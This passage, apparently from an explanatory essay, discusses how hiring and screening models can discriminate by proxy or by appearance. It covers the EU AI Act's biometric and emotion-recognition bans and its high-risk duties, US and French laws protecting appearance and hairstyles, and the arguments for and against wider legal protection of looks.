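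With enough details about the applicants, an auditor can nearly always find some combination of features that, among those a model rejected, only men share, perhaps by chance. Weerts and colleagues would require a plausible reason for the link between the features and the group. This removes many accidental matches but brings back the dispute over whether anyone can imagine changing a person's race or sex alone. Their approach works best for features explicitly connected to the group, such as the word "husband" or attendance at a single-sex school, and is much harder to apply to pixels.

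### What the EU's AI Act adds

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned biometric categorisation that uses people's faces or other bodily data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. For example, a company could not sell a tool in the EU that uses photographs to sort people by sexual orientation. The list omits sex, age, disability and attractiveness. The ban covers systems intended to infer a listed attribute, so it does not clearly cover a hiring model that picks up traces of race while predicting something else.

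The second ban covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply it to job applicants as well as staff. Software that scores enthusiasm from an applicant's face or voice falls under the ban, but software that analyses only the words in a covering letter does not, because text is not biometric data. Emotify would probably fall outside it too, because applicants judge other people's expressions and the test does not infer the applicants' own emotions. Software that estimates personality from video is a borderline case, and whether the ban applies may depend on whether the software infers emotions in the process.

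Hiring systems that the Act permits generally count as high-risk, as do many systems that decide on welfare benefits. Their developers must examine training data for bias, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which would help auditors who otherwise lack group labels. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary discrimination law applies to these systems in the meantime.

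### Where the law protects appearance

Neither Title VII nor the EU's equality directives list appearance, but a few places go further:

| Place | What the law covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| France | Physical appearance | Genuine and proportionate job requirements |
| District of Columbia | Bodily characteristics, dress and grooming, including hairstyles and beards | Uniform standards with a reasonable business purpose |
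| New York City | Height and weight, since November 2023 | Jobs for which height or weight is essential |
| Michigan | Height and weight, since the 1970s | Genuine job requirements |
| More than 20 US states | Hair texture and styles associated with race | Varies by state |

The hair laws address a gap in Title VII. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against a Black woman who had lost a job offer because she refused to cut off her dreadlocks. The court reasoned that Title VII protects traits people cannot change, and that a hairstyle is not one of them. California passed the first state law against this kind of discrimination in 2019. Such laws can be narrow. In 2024 a Texas judge held that the state's hair law did not prevent a school from limiting the length of a Black student's locs.

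Where the law does not ban appearance discrimination itself, an employer may often reject people for their looks, with or without a model, provided this does not lead to unlawful discrimination on another ground. In most of the United States, an employer could lawfully use a model that favours attractive faces if it did so equally across protected groups. That condition is hard to meet, because judgements of attractiveness also depend on age, and some visible differences are disabilities. The law also protects religious dress. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for the EEOC against the clothing chain Abercrombie & Fitch, which had rejected a Muslim applicant because her headscarf conflicted with its "look policy".

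Whether a photograph score is legal can therefore depend on location. A model that rewards suits and penalises streetwear could break the law in the District of Columbia, which protects styles of dress. An employer there may impose a uniform dress standard for a good business reason, but a score that applicants know nothing about is hard to describe as a standard. In most US states, applicants would have to show that the model disadvantaged a protected group.

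### Whether to protect looks more widely

The case for wider protection is that looks have no bearing on most jobs, people can only partly change them, and comparisons between men and women or between racial groups can miss their influence. In the beauty-filter experiment, retouching a face changed models' answers about unrelated traits. If many employers use the same model, it is also harder for them to argue that an applicant whom one interviewer dislikes can try another with different tastes.

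Opponents of regulating appearance discrimination argue that appearance is too vague a category. Nobody records which applicants are attractive, and a court might have to rate the claimant's face. Appearance also includes choices that can matter at work, such as whether a salesperson dresses neatly, and employers might face claims over ordinary judgements. Opponents also point out that some customers respond to looks. This is their least persuasive argument, because the law does not generally let employers excuse racial discrimination by citing customers' preferences.

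Counterfactual edits partly answer the objection that appearance discrimination is hard to prove. If editing only an applicant's apparent weight or face shape changes a model's score, a court does not need to decide how attractive the applicant is. Human interviewers cannot be tested as cleanly. This is a reason for the law to begin with automated decisions, even though people's prejudices about looks are older and probably more widespread.

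A narrower option is to keep photographs and facial video out of automated screening unless the employer can show that appearance matters for the job. This would avoid having to define attractiveness, and actors and models could still submit pictures. Zuiderveen Borgesius also prefers rules for particular sectors to a single law on AI, because different values are at stake in each sector. A rule about photographs would not cover a predictive model that penalises an unusual hobby or a way of playing a game. A law that did would have to require employers to justify every feature that affects a decision, whether or not it disadvantages a protected group, and few legislatures have required this.
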